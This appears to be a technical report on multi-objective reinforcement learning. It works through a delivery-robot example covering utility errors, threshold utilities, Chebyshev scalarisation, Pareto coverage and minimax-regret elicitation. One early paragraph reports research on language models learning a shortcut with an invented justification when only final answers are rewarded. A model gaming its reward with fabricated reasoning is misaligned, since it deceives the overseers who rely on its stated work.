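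Xu argues that language models have this problem. If training rewards only the correct final answer, a sound derivation may earn the same reward as a shortcut with an invented justification, and a tiny change in the reward can decide which one the model learns. A small additional reward can also break the tie in the intended direction. Xu's theorems concern exactly optimal policies, so they show how an abrupt change could arise but not how often ordinary training produces one. Karwowski and colleagues cite a more general result from 2020, in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits relevant features can have arbitrarily bad results.

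A slight curve in the true utility can cause a similar loss. Suppose the user's utility is the weighted sum minus 0.01 × (10 − safety)², because each lost unit of safety matters a little more than the one before. This utility is almost linear near a safety of 10, and dropping to 9 adds a penalty of only 0.01. Dropping to 0 adds a penalty of 1, so the same flip from C to A loses 1.1. The error from treating a smooth utility as linear grows roughly with the square of the distance, so switching to a distant policy is riskier than switching to a nearby one, even when the policies appear to tie. The loss can be far larger if the utility has a threshold.

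Some users also need behaviour to stay steady. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that adjusts the weights on its objectives while carrying a loose stack. Suddenly switching weights could cause problems even if the robot would do well under either setting alone. The system therefore updates the weights less often than it chooses movements and holds them constant between updates. Training also adds a penalty of λ times the squared change in the weights. λ ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 and is higher in stable conditions and lower otherwise, so the robot can still react quickly to a new command or a change of posture.

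Smoothing the weights does not prevent abrupt changes in behaviour if a small change in the weights can select a very different policy. For the delivery robot with {A, C}, a change from 0.495 to 0.505 would incur a penalty of at most 0.0001 but reverse the robot's behaviour. A change from 0.6 to 0.9 would incur a penalty of up to 0.09 without affecting behaviour, because A is best at both weights. The four-legged robot uses one network that takes the weights as an input, so the penalty helps to the extent that the network's behaviour changes gradually with the weights.

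De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that such networks can score well on standard metrics while ignoring the requested weights. Expected utility, for example, is calculated from the best result for each user that the network produced under any request, even if that user's own request produced something else. They propose using rank correlation to measure whether a higher weight on an objective reliably brings a higher return on it.

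Their measure would detect an agent that ignores its user, but it can miss a flip. With weights of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, the set {A, C} gives a rank correlation of about 0.87 between the weight on speed and the speed delivered. The delivered speed changes in the right direction, but in a single jump. An operator who needs gradual control should also measure the largest change in behaviour between neighbouring weights.

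### When the choice moves continuously

A different utility can make the selected value vector move smoothly, provided that policies can be mixed. Kubo and colleagues prove this for their smooth version of the Chebyshev utility. With weights ωᵢ, an ideal point I and a smoothing parameter τ, maximising this utility is equivalent to minimising

Φ(v, ω) = Σ exp( ωᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ) / τ )

The proof requires every weight to be at least some δ > 0, and the ideal point to be strictly better than anything achievable on each objective. Φ is then strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, like a bowl. (Equivalently, −Φ is strongly concave.) It has only one lowest point on the convex set of achievable value vectors. Changing the weights by h alters the slope of the bowl by at most Uh, and this can move its lowest point by at most

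(U/μ) · h

A weighted sum has no curvature, so μ would be zero and the bound would be infinite. For the smooth Chebyshev utility, the constants are

μ = (δ/τ)² · exp(δα/τ)
U = (1/τ)(1 + β/τ) · exp(β/τ)

where α is the smallest gap between the ideal point and the best achievable score on any objective, and β is the largest gap to the worst achievable score. If A and C can be mixed, the ideal point is (11, 11), δ is 0.1 and τ is 1, then α is 1, β is 11 and U/μ is about 65 million. This says almost nothing, since no two value vectors are more than 14.1 apart. The constant becomes even larger as δ or τ approaches zero.

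The actual movement is much gentler. Among mixtures of A and C, the selected speed works out as

speed = 12a − 1 + τ · ln( a / (1 − a) )

as long as this is between 0 and 10. With τ = 1, moving the weight from 0.495 to 0.505 raises the speed from 4.92 to 5.08, where the linear utility would have raised it from 0 to 10. A larger τ makes the choice more sensitive, because the smooth Chebyshev utility then approaches a weighted sum and the jump gradually returns.

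This steadiness reduces utility for a user whose true utility is linear. At a weight of 0.7, the formula gives a speed of 8.25 and a safety of 1.75, for a utility of 6.30, while A alone gives 7. The smoothing therefore loses 0.70, seven times the loss from the flip it was meant to prevent. A user whose true utility is the smooth Chebyshev function loses nothing.

Another way to smooth the choice is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable. Xu proves that this bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward. However, the agent loses some reward and behaves more randomly. In a one-off choice between A and C with a bonus of strength 1, the robot would run A on 47.5% of trips at a weight of 0.495 and on 52.5% at 0.505. A linear user would lose at most 0.28 on average. The average would be steady, but each trip would still be either very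 fast or very slow.

Kubo and colleagues compared both kinds of smoothing on a task with four states and two actions, using 100 evenly spaced preferences. Linear weights produced only the corners of the front. CAPQL, an earlier method with a fixed entropy bonus, filled more of the space between them but could drift away from the front. Their method penalises each new policy for differing from the previous one, and this penalty fades as the policy settles. The method reached the front accurately and covered it more evenly at all three settings tested.

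Their theorem guarantees a continuous path of value vectors but not of behaviour, because different policies can have the same values. They also prove that, after any finite number of exact updates, the policy itself changes continuously with the preferences, but they leave open whether this holds in the limit. Neither result covers the neural-network version.

None of this helps the robot's operator, who does not allow mixing. With any utility, a choice from a finite list either stays the same or jumps as the weights change. The operator can still prevent repeated switching by keeping the current policy until another policy's utility exceeds its own by more than a set margin. With {A, C} and a margin of 0.2, the robot would switch from C to A only above a weight of 0.51, and back to C only below 0.49. The loss from this delay is never more than 0.2 under the elicited utility.

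## Thresholds and utilities of the wrong form

The robot's user may care only about speed once safety reaches a threshold t, and only about safety below it:

u(v) = speed, if safety is t or more
u(v) = safety − 10, if safety is below t

Subtracting 10 ranks every policy that misses the threshold below every policy that meets it. Vamplew and colleagues used a utility of the same shape in their overestimation experiment. (The robot and quarter-circle calculations in this section are original to this report, as are the bounds for thresholds.)

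Suppose the true threshold is 5.1 and the system estimates it at 5. The offered set is complete and its listed values are exact:

| Policy | Value | True utility (threshold 5.1) | Elicited utility (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | −10 | −10 |
| B | (6, 5) | −5 | 6 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |

The system selects B, and the user loses 5. An error of 0.001 in the threshold would cause the same loss, because B's safety is exactly 5. If the true threshold were 5 and the estimate 5.1, the system would select C instead of B, and the user would lose 6.

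The combined bound, ε + 2δ + 2Lη, still holds. The coverage gap ε is zero, and the last term drops out because the listed values are exact. The utility error δ is 11, the difference between B's two utilities, so the bound is 22, although this user's loss cannot exceed 10 whichever policy is chosen. With a linear utility, an error of 0.1 in the weight changes the utility of any of the three policies by at most 1, and a smaller error changes it by less. With a threshold, δ stays at 11 however small the error in the threshold, as long as B lies between the true value and the estimate.

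### A near miss in the offered set

An ε-Pareto set doesn't help when its nearest policy falls just short of the threshold. Suppose the system uses the correct threshold of 5, but learning has found (6, 4.99) instead of B. The offered set is then an additive 0.01-Pareto set. The near-copy of B has a utility of −5.01, so the system correctly selects C, and the user loses the 6 that B would have given. The choice and the loss would be the same if the near-copy's safety were 4.9999.

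How much a near miss costs also depends on the front. Let g(t) be the highest speed of any policy with safety of at least t. If some policy reaches a safety of t + ε, the coverage gap of an additive ε-Pareto set for this user is at most

g(t) − g(t + ε) + ε

This follows from considering the fastest policy with safety of at least t + ε. The offered set contains a policy at most ε worse on each objective, which therefore meets the threshold and has a speed of at least g(t + ε) − ε.

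For the robot, g drops from 6 to 0 as soon as the threshold passes 5, so the bound is at least 6. On the quarter-circle front, where speed² + safety² = 100, raising the threshold from 5 to 5.1 lowers the best speed only from 8.66 to 8.60. With ε at 0.1, the gap is at most 0.16. A threshold user is therefore reasonably safe from a large loss on a front with many closely spaced policies, even though the utility has no Lipschitz constant.

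### Safety margins and slopes

An operator can guard against a wrong threshold by requiring more safety than the estimated threshold. If the threshold estimate may be off by up to h and each listed score by up to η, a policy certainly meets the true threshold when its listed safety is at least the estimated threshold plus h + η.

If h is 0.1 and the values are exact, the robot's operator would require a safety of 5.1 and run C. This choice is right if the true threshold is 5.1, but it loses 6 units of utility if the threshold is 5. If q is the probability that B misses the true threshold, B is worth 6 − 11q on average and C is worth 0, so the margin raises average utility only if q is above 6/11, about 55%. On the quarter circle, the same margin loses at most 0.12 for any true threshold between 4.9 and 5.1.

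Another remedy is to replace the jump with a slope, so that utility falls linearly from its passing value to its failing value as safety drops from t to t − 1. With a threshold of 5.1, B is nine-tenths of the way up the slope and worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4.9. The error of 0.1 in the threshold now changes B's utility by 1.1 instead of 11, and the bound falls from 22 to 2.2. B is the right choice under either threshold.

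Using a slope helps only if the user's own concern is gradual. If 5.1 is a legal limit, B is worth −5, and a system that uses the slope will select B and lose 5 even when it has the exact limit. The slope also has to be wide. Its Lipschitz constant is 17 when it is one unit wide and the threshold is 5, so errors of 0.25 in the listed scores would still add 8.5 to the bound. Narrowing the slope to a tenth of a unit raises the constant to 152. The radiotherapy planner described earlier does not have to guess the width, because the clinician gives it both a desired dose and an acceptable one.

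### When the true utility is not a weighted sum

A smooth utility can cause just as much trouble if the system assumes the wrong form. Suppose the user's true utility is

u(v) = √(speed × safety)

This user has no use for a policy that scores zero on either objective, so A and C are worth 0. B is worth √30, or about 5.48. If the offered set is {A, C}, the certificate of 0.5 for linear utilities is still correct, but this user loses 5.48, all the utility the task could have provided. The combined bound holds if ε is the gap under the true utility, which is also 5.48, but the operator has no reason to suspect the gap is that large.

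A certificate for the whole Pareto front limits this user's loss, but the limit is larger than ε. The square root has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without bound as a score approaches zero. It is still continuous, and with scores between 0 and 10, an additive ε-Pareto set loses at most √(10ε). This bound is 1 when ε is 0.1 and 0.32 when ε is 0.01, so making ε ten times smaller only reduces the bound to about a third.

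The user can lose a lot even when the linear gap is zero. Suppose the compromise policy were worth (4, 4) instead of (6, 5). It would still be on the Pareto front, since neither A nor C matches it on both objectives. But its weighted sum would be 4 at every weight, and the better of A and C always has a weighted sum of at least 5. The set {A, C} would then have a linear gap of zero, and the user with the square-root utility would lose 4.

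The point (4, 4) lies on the inner side of the straight line from A to C. A front with such points is concave there, meaning that it bends inwards between two policies. Whatever the weights, one of those two policies has a higher weighted sum than any policy in the concave stretch, so a linear method cannot find the policies in that stretch. This is why only four of the ten policies in the experiment by Vamplew and colleagues could be best for a linear utility.

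Mixing policies at random would fill in these stretches. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that if policies may act at random, their value vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Linear methods with positive weights can then reach every Pareto-optimal policy. If the robot ran A on half its trips and C on the other half, it would average (5, 5), which is worth 5 to the square-root user, only 0.48 less than B.

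### What Chebyshev utilities repair

A Chebyshev utility can reach policies in a concave stretch of the Pareto front. Qiu and colleagues analyse a version whose ideal point lies slightly above the best achievable score on each objective. They prove that varying the positive weights can produce every Pareto-optimal policy, even if policies must be deterministic.

Weights inversely proportional to a policy's shortfalls select that policy. The policy (7, 3), which no linear weighting selects, falls 3 short of the ideal (10, 10) on speed and 7 short on safety. Weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety make both weighted shortfalls 2.1, so its penalty is 2.1. A policy with a lower penalty would need a smaller shortfall on both objectives, and no such policy exists. At these weights, B's penalty is 2.8, A's is 3 and C's is 7. The ideal point must lie a little above the best scores because a shortfall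 of zero would require an infinite weight.

If the operator allows mixing, plain Chebyshev weights give gradual control, much as the smooth version does. With the ideal at (10, 10), a weight *a* on speed selects the mixture of A and C with speed 10*a*. Qiu and colleagues show the same effect with two actions with values (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

The plain version can tie a dominated policy with the one that dominates it, as it did with (6, 5) and (7, 5). Qiu and colleagues prove that its solutions are in general only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective. A solution that is unique for its weights is always fully Pareto-optimal, but uniqueness is hard to check. They also warn that comparing estimated values to remove the solutions that are only weakly Pareto-optimal may be numerically unstable.

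The smooth version removes these ties. Its penalty, τ times the logarithm of the sum Φ given earlier, differs from the plain one by at most τ ln d for d objectives, or 0.07 for two objectives with τ = 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues prove that if policies can't act at random, the smooth version finds the whole front only when τ is below a limit that depends on the task. This is because the function approaches a weighted sum as τ grows, as *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes. If the robot's list includes (7, 3), the smooth version still selects it at a weight of 0.67 when τ = 2, but no weight selects it when τ = 5.

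The ideal point can also be a source of error. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks for testing multi-objective learning, found the smooth version the most robust method on fronts with strong concave stretches. But the ideal point isn't known in advance, so the researchers had to use an estimate that changes during training. Suppose the robot's user has equal Chebyshev weights and a true ideal of (10, 10), but the system estimates the ideal speed to be above 16. B then appears to fall far short on speed, so the system selects A, and the user loses 2.5 even though the weights are correct.

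Weights also don't carry over from one form of utility function to another. A user with a linear utility and a weight of 0.7 on speed wants A, which has a utility of 7. If the system treats 0.7 as a Chebyshev weight, it selects B from the original three policies, and the user loses 1.3 in utility.

Qiu and colleagues also give learning algorithms for both versions. One of them explores the task once and then handles any weights without more data. The amount of data it needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. However, the result is a random mixture of the policies learned along the way, so the robot's operator can't use it. They leave open the question of an efficient algorithm for policies without randomness.

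### Utilities that no policy maximises

The formula for the loss assumes that a best policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto proves that for any continuous utility of the expected returns, a task with finitely many states and actions has a best policy from each starting state, though that policy may need to choose actions at random. If the utility has a jump, there may be no best policy. In his example, two actions give returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility is half the first expected return plus the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first is above zero. Taking the first action with probability p gives a utility of 2 − p/2 if p is positive, but only 1 if p is zero. Any policy that earns the bonus is therefore worse than one with a smaller positive p, so no policy is best.

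The robot would have this problem if its operator allowed mixing and the user required a safety of strictly more than 5. Mixing B with an ever smaller share of C would bring the speed ever closer to 6 without reaching it. If a safety of exactly 5 is enough, B is best. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez) gives an earlier counterexample, in which the utility is 1 divided by the difference between the two scores, and 0 when they are equal. This utility grows without limit as the scores approach each other, so every policy falls infinitely short. The robot's operator avoids this problem by banning mixing, but the ban also allows the front to have concave stretches.

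Even a continuous utility may have no policy that is best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto gives a Chebyshev example in which the agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The ideal point is (3.5, 20), with weights 1 and 1/19. From the start, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with penalties of 0.5 and 1, so the agent should plan to take (2, 20). From the second step alone, the penalties are 1.5 and 1, so (3, 1) looks better. An agent that chose again at the second step and ignored what it had already collected would abandon the better plan. This can't happen if the utility is a weighted sum or a strictly increasing function of one.

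Standard learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a whole run from the values of its later steps. The equation does not hold in cases like this one. Tercan and Prabhu report that earlier methods for ranked objectives with thresholds therefore had no theoretical guarantees, and that some failed to reach the goal.

Vamplew and colleagues describe a related failure. In their example, an agent can reach a state with two equally good actions, worth (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). The utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two, so both are worth 9. An agent that breaks the tie at random learns the average, (7, −3, −3), which appears to be worth only 5, so it takes another route worth 7. Random tie-breaking usually led the agent to settle on the wrong route across a wide range of learning settings. A fixed tie-breaking rule lowered the share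 of trials with wrong outcomes by almost 30 percentage points but did not eliminate them. Under a linear utility, the average of two equally good outcomes is just as good as either, so the problem does not arise.

### Preferences that no utility expresses

Some preferences have no utility function. Suppose a user always prefers the safer policy, however small the difference, and considers speed only when two policies are equally safe, which is called a lexicographic order. At every level of safety, a utility would have to give a fast policy a higher number than a slow one, and the gaps between these numbers could not overlap across levels. A continuous safety scale has more levels than the number line has room for separate gaps, so no utility can represent this order. A finite list of policies does have a utility, since the operator can number them from worst to best.

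Rodriguez-Soto proves a partial remedy for the general case. If a user can compare any two policies, the comparisons are consistent, and a best policy exists at every state, then some utility function has exactly the same best policies. His proof gives the best policy at each state a positive number and every other policy zero. This utility identifies the best policy when it is available but does not rank the others. For a robot user who puts safety first, it could give C a 1 and both A and B a 0. If C were missing from the offered set, A and B would tie, even though the user prefers B.

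### Testing the form and covering the front

Before relying on a linear certificate, an operator can test whether the user's utility is linear. A user with a linear utility can't prefer the midpoint between two value vectors to both ends, or both ends to the midpoint. For the square-root user, the midpoint (5, 5) is worth 5 while A and C are worth nothing, so the operator can detect the wrong form with one question about the midpoint. Questions about the offered policies alone would not reveal it, because this user would call A and C equal, which fits a linear utility with a weight of 0.5.

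The test can miss a threshold. For the user whose threshold is 5.1, A is worth −10, C is worth 0 and (5, 5) is worth −5, which is the average a linear utility would give. Comparisons among policies that all meet the threshold also look linear, because only speed counts there. An operator who suspects a threshold should compare equally fast policies that differ slightly in safety, at several levels of safety. A single answer that contradicts the linear form isn't conclusive either, since people make mistakes and the midpoint may be a hypothetical policy.

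The most general remedy is to learn the whole Pareto front, which contains a best policy for every strictly increasing utility that has one. IPRO does this with a certificate. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains one network on the agent's own past runs and can find policies on concave parts of the front. Pareto Q-learning, an older method, learns many Pareto-optimal policies at once by storing values for every state and action. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared it with linear and Chebyshev Q-learning on a concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, training the latter two at 11 evenly spaced weights. All three reached a similar hypervolume, the area of score space that a set dominates, but Pareto Q-learning reached it much faster.

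Hypervolume is a poor measure of what a set leaves out. Adding (7, 3) to the robot's list raises the hypervolume only from 30 to 33, but gives a user with a safety threshold of 3 an extra unit of speed. Shah and Jeewa found in their tests that the linear and Chebyshev methods often lost solutions discovered during learning, and that it was hard to choose weights that covered the whole front. Pareto Q-learning does not require choosing weights, but it needs so much memory that it scales poorly to larger tasks.

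A full front also takes longer to evaluate, and it helps only if the selection method changes too. If the robot's list contained A, C and (4, 4), a system that still chose by weighted sum would never select (4, 4), and the square-root user would lose the same 4. To avoid this loss, the operator would have to elicit a utility of a different form or let the user choose directly from the list.

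## Choosing when several utilities remain possible

A user's answers usually narrow the weights down without fixing them. Suppose the robot's user has answered enough questions to show that the weight on speed is between 0.45 and 0.55. The system could take the midpoint and treat it as correct. Or it could keep the whole range and choose a policy that cannot turn out badly anywhere in it. (The robot calculations in this section are original to this report, as are the derivations without a cited source.)

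### Maximum regret

Let W be the set of weights still considered possible, and let V(w) again be the highest utility that any policy gives a user with weights w. A policy's maximum regret is the largest loss it could cause over W:

MR(π) = max{ V(w) − w·v(π) : w ∈ W }

The minimax-regret choice is the policy with the smallest maximum regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes this as a game in which the system picks a policy and an adversary then picks the possible reward under which that policy loses most. If a policy's maximum regret is 0.05, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.05 under any of the possible weights.

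For a fixed policy, the loss is a convex function of the true weights, so it is largest at a corner of W. For the robot, the system only has to check 0.45 and 0.55:

| Policy | Loss at 0.45 | Loss at 0.55 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

B is the minimax-regret choice. B would also be the choice if the weight were estimated as 0.5, but the single-estimate bound would guarantee only that the loss is at most 1.0, because an error of 0.05 in the weight can change the utilities of A and C by 0.5 each. The maximum regret is much smaller because each comparison uses the same weights for both policies.

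The two methods can also choose differently. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.72, the midpoint is 0.56 and selects A. But A loses 2.0 if the true weight is 0.40, while B never loses more than 1.48.

### Regret computed from an incomplete set

The definition uses V, the best achievable utility, which the system doesn't know if learning has missed some policies. It can only compare each policy with the best one in the offered set S. Call the result the computed regret, MR_S(π). If the coverage gap is at most ε for every weight in W, the best offered utility is never more than ε below V, so

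MR_S(π) ≤ MR(π) ≤ MR_S(π) + ε

The computed regret MR_S(π) is never higher than the true regret, and it is too low by at most the coverage gap ε. If each listed score may also be off by up to η, the difference between two policies' scores can be off by up to 2η, so the true regret is at most MR_S(π) + ε + 2η.

Suppose learning never found B. The coverage gap of {A, C} is then 0.5:

| Choice | Computed regret | True maximum regret |
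|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| A and C on half the trips each | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Running each policy half the time gives an average of (5, 5), which is worth 5 at every weight. This would almost halve the maximum regret, but the robot's operator does not allow it. The computed figures are too low by at most 0.05, far less than the gap of 0.5, because the gap reaches 0.5 only at a weight of 0.5, where none of the three choices has its largest loss.

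### One ε or two

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives two bounds for a system that minimises computed regret. The lowest computed regret is at most ε below the lowest true maximum regret. The chosen policy's true maximum regret is at most 2ε above the lowest possible.

For their method, the 2ε can be replaced by ε. Let π̃ be the policy with the lowest computed regret and π* the one with the lowest true maximum regret. Then

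MR(π̃) ≤ MR_S(π̃) + ε ≤ MR_S(π*) + ε ≤ MR(π*) + ε

The middle inequality holds because π̃ has the lowest computed regret. The last one holds because comparing against fewer policies cannot raise the computed regret.

This argument holds only if the system could have chosen π*. Regan and Boutilier's method allows this, because their linear program searches every policy, including random ones, and uses the incomplete set only for comparison. On the robot task, such a program would compare policies against A and C but could still choose a mixture that uses B on ten trips out of eleven and C on the other. That mixture's maximum regret is 0.095, which exceeds the lowest possible, 0.048, by far less than 0.5.

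The second ε is needed when a system can only run A, C or mixtures of them. The system would run each half the time, with a maximum regret of 0.55. This exceeds the lowest possible value by 0.502, slightly more than the gap. By the minimax theorem, the excess is at most 2ε when the system can mix the offered policies.

Neither bound holds for an operator who bans mixing. Suppose the only policies are A, C and a compromise worth (4.9, 4.9). No weight makes the compromise best, so {A, C} has a coverage gap of zero for linear utilities. But if the weight could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, the compromise is the safest choice, because it loses at most 0.6 while A and C can each lose 1.0. This operator needs an additive ε-Pareto set, which contains a policy at most ε worse than π* on every objective. The maximum regret of the system's choice is then within 2ε of the lowest possible.

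### Finding the policies that matter

Regan and Boutilier study imprecise-reward decision processes, in which the states, actions and transition probabilities are known but the reward function is known only to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Unknown weights on known objectives are a special case, because each weight vector produces one reward function.

They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one possible reward function. This is stricter than being on the Pareto front and rules out policies such as (7, 3). Only nondominated policies are needed for comparison, because for any reward the adversary picks, the loss is largest when measured against a policy that is optimal for that reward.

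Regan and Boutilier designed an algorithm called πWitness to list these policies. It starts with one nondominated policy and checks whether changing the action in one state of a stored policy would beat every stored policy under some possible reward. When it finds such a change, it solves the task for that reward and stores the solution. The list is complete when no such change exists for any stored policy.

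They tested the algorithm on random tasks with 64 states whose reward was a sum of one to four parts, each depending on a different yes-or-no feature of the state:

| Reward dimensions | Nondominated policies, on average | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The size of the task mattered much less. With the number of reward dimensions fixed, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11.3.

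These counts may make high-dimensional rewards look easier than they are. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) found an average of 10,697 nondominated policies on 64-state tasks with only four reward dimensions. The difference probably arises because Regan and Boutilier count two dimensions for each feature, one reward for "yes" and one for "no", although only the difference between the two rewards can affect the choice of policy. Their eight dimensions are therefore equivalent to four, and their two to one. With a single feature, the choice depends only on whether the agent should seek or avoid it, which fits the average of two policies.

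A small part of the list is usually enough to approximate minimax regret closely. On tasks with six reward dimensions, the error in minimax regret fell below 2% after πWitness found 300 policies for 128 states, or 500 for 256 states. However, πWitness cannot compute the remaining error, so a user would not know how far to trust the result.

Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solved this problem with the nondominated region vertex algorithm, which applies to reward functions the theorem that the coverage gap is largest at a corner weight. For each stored policy, the algorithm finds the corners of the region where that policy is the best one stored. It solves the task at every corner and adds the policy from the corner with the largest gap, stopping when no corner has a gap above the chosen ε. Because it solves the task exactly at each corner,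 it measures the gap itself, whereas optimistic linear support begins with an upper limit on the gap.

On random tasks with 128 states, the gap fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The initial value is the gap with no policies stored, so even one mediocre policy would have removed much of it. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its speed advantage shrank as the number of reward dimensions grew.

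### Questions that reduce regret

The system can also use maximum regret to choose its questions, as Wilde, Kulić and Smith did when they selected pairs of paths. Regan and Boutilier asked "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", with b at the midpoint of the range still possible. To choose the action and state, their method multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's policy, takes that action in that state, so a wide range does not matter if neither policy ever takes that action there.

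In simulations on 20 random tasks, each with 50 unknown rewards, the method reduced maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, which proves that the chosen policy is optimal. It had usually found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and used the rest to prove it. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler method that always asked about the widest range reduced this to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

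In a second test, the system had to divide computing resources between two servers when the benefit to each server was unknown. The method queried only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action on average, and regret was almost zero after 200 queries.

In the robot example, the system can identify the best policy without knowing the exact weight. Between 0.45 and 0.55, A is never the best policy, and C is best only below 5/11. If one more answer establishes that the weight is at least 0.46, B is best at every remaining weight, so its maximum regret is zero. The weight could still be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.55, but asking about it again would not improve the choice.

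### Pruning and adding as answers arrive

Each answer shrinks the set of possible rewards, so some stored policies stop being the best anywhere. Regan and Boutilier used this to keep the stored set small while making it more accurate. Before any questions, their system computes an initial set of policies. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Find the minimax-regret policy, using the stored set for comparison.
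2. Ask a question based on that policy, and remove the rewards that the answer rules out.
3. Delete stored policies that are no longer the best for any remaining reward.
4. Run the vertex algorithm on the remaining rewards to add new policies.

The third step makes room for the fourth, so the comparison stays fast while the gap shrinks. The system should stop once the computed regret plus ε is at most the loss the user can tolerate. (The printed algorithm tests the computed regret alone, but the text of the paper includes ε. Without it, a system with a poor stored set could stop too early.)

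They tested the loop on a simulated system that helps people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. At each of 14 steps, it can wait, give a prompt at one of several strengths, or call a caregiver. The penalties and rewards had 12 unknown parameters. To keep each regret calculation under a second, the system stored less than 5% of the nondominated policies, and it had ten seconds to update them while waiting for each answer.

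With a fixed set of policies, guaranteed regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at roughly 18% of its initial level. When the system pruned and added policies, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. Reaching 20% of the initial regret took about 12 questions with these updates and almost 35 without them. The answers were simulated and contained no mistakes.

Deleting policies in this way is riskier for an operator who bans mixing. It would remove the compromise worth (4.9, 4.9), although that was the safest choice. That operator should delete a policy only if another stored policy is at least as good under every possible weight.

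### Another policy or another answer

The guaranteed limit on the loss has two parts, the computed regret and the coverage gap. More answers can reduce the computed regret to zero, but they cannot add a policy that the set lacks for the user's true weights. This is why results with the fixed set stopped improving in the dementia experiment.

Suppose the robot has only A and C, and the weight is between 0.45 and 0.55. The computed regret is 1.0 and the gap is 0.5, so the operator can guarantee a loss of at most 1.5. Asking whether the weight is above 0.5 would settle the choice. Either answer would reduce the computed regret to zero and the guaranteed maximum loss to 0.5.

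Training at a weight of 0.5 could do better or worse. If it found nothing new, the gap would be zero, but the limit would still be 1.0. In fact, it would find B, and the limit would fall to 0.05 once the solver confirmed that nothing else was missing. Comparing the two parts shows which one is certain to shrink, but it can underrate training, because a new policy that is a good compromise can reduce both at once.

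Once the set of policies is complete, more training cannot reduce regret, but asking about the utility can. For example, if the robot has all three policies and the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, B is the minimax-regret choice and can lose up to 1.7. Learning whether the weight is above 0.5 would reduce the maximum regret to 0.5. An operator comparing training with questions should also divide each expected reduction in regret by its cost, since an hour of training may be cheaper than an hour of a clinician's time.

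Sometimes the operator can prepare only a few policies but will learn the user's weights just before the robot runs. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for a rescue team that must train for several possible layouts of a disaster area. The candidate environments may differ in their rewards, so each could also represent a possible utility. The aim is to find k policies such that at least one is close to optimal for each candidate.

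If a robot's user may have a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the best single policy is B, with a maximum regret of 2.8. The best pair, A and C, lowers the maximum regret to 0.5, and having all three policies available lowers it to zero. In six kinds of simulated task, Lutz and colleagues likewise found that adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, and in two of the six it eliminated regret.

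### Is the worst case too cautious?

Minimax regret ignores how likely each possible weight is. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the robot user's weight is 0.7 and a 5% chance that it is 0.4. Choosing B loses at most 1.3 and choosing A can lose 2.0, so minimax regret selects B. But A's expected utility is 6.85, while B's is only about 5.69. Selecting B means accepting a 95% chance of losing 1.3 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 2.0.

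The maximin rule, which maximises the worst-case utility, can be far more cautious than minimax regret. If the weight is between 0.5 and 0.9, B is never worth less than 5.5 and A can be worth as little as 5, so maximin selects B. But if the weight is 0.9, choosing B loses 3.1. Minimax regret selects A, which never loses more than 0.5, because a low utility counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better. In Regan and Boutilier's simulations, minimax regret chose policies that were much better under the true rewards than those maximin chose. After the first few questions, it also gave better worst-case utility, because it led to more useful questions.

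Training for the average can favour a model that neglects a difficult group of preferences. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trains a single model to serve users with different preferences, proves that this can happen when the group has a probability below one half. In the robot example, A is a sensible choice for one user whose weight is uncertain, but if 5% of a large population have a weight of 0.4, those users lose 2.0 every time A is used.

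The same work proves that a model within ε of the best result for every preference is also within ε of the best possible worst-case result. The reverse does not hold, since a model can have the best worst case and still do poorly on easier preferences. The largest gap measured on a grid of preferences is only a lower bound on ε.

An operator who trusts the probabilities should maximise average utility, and can still use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking questions. As the answers narrow the range of possible utilities, minimising maximum regret loses less average utility, and the two criteria usually lead to the same policy.

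### The cost of computing it

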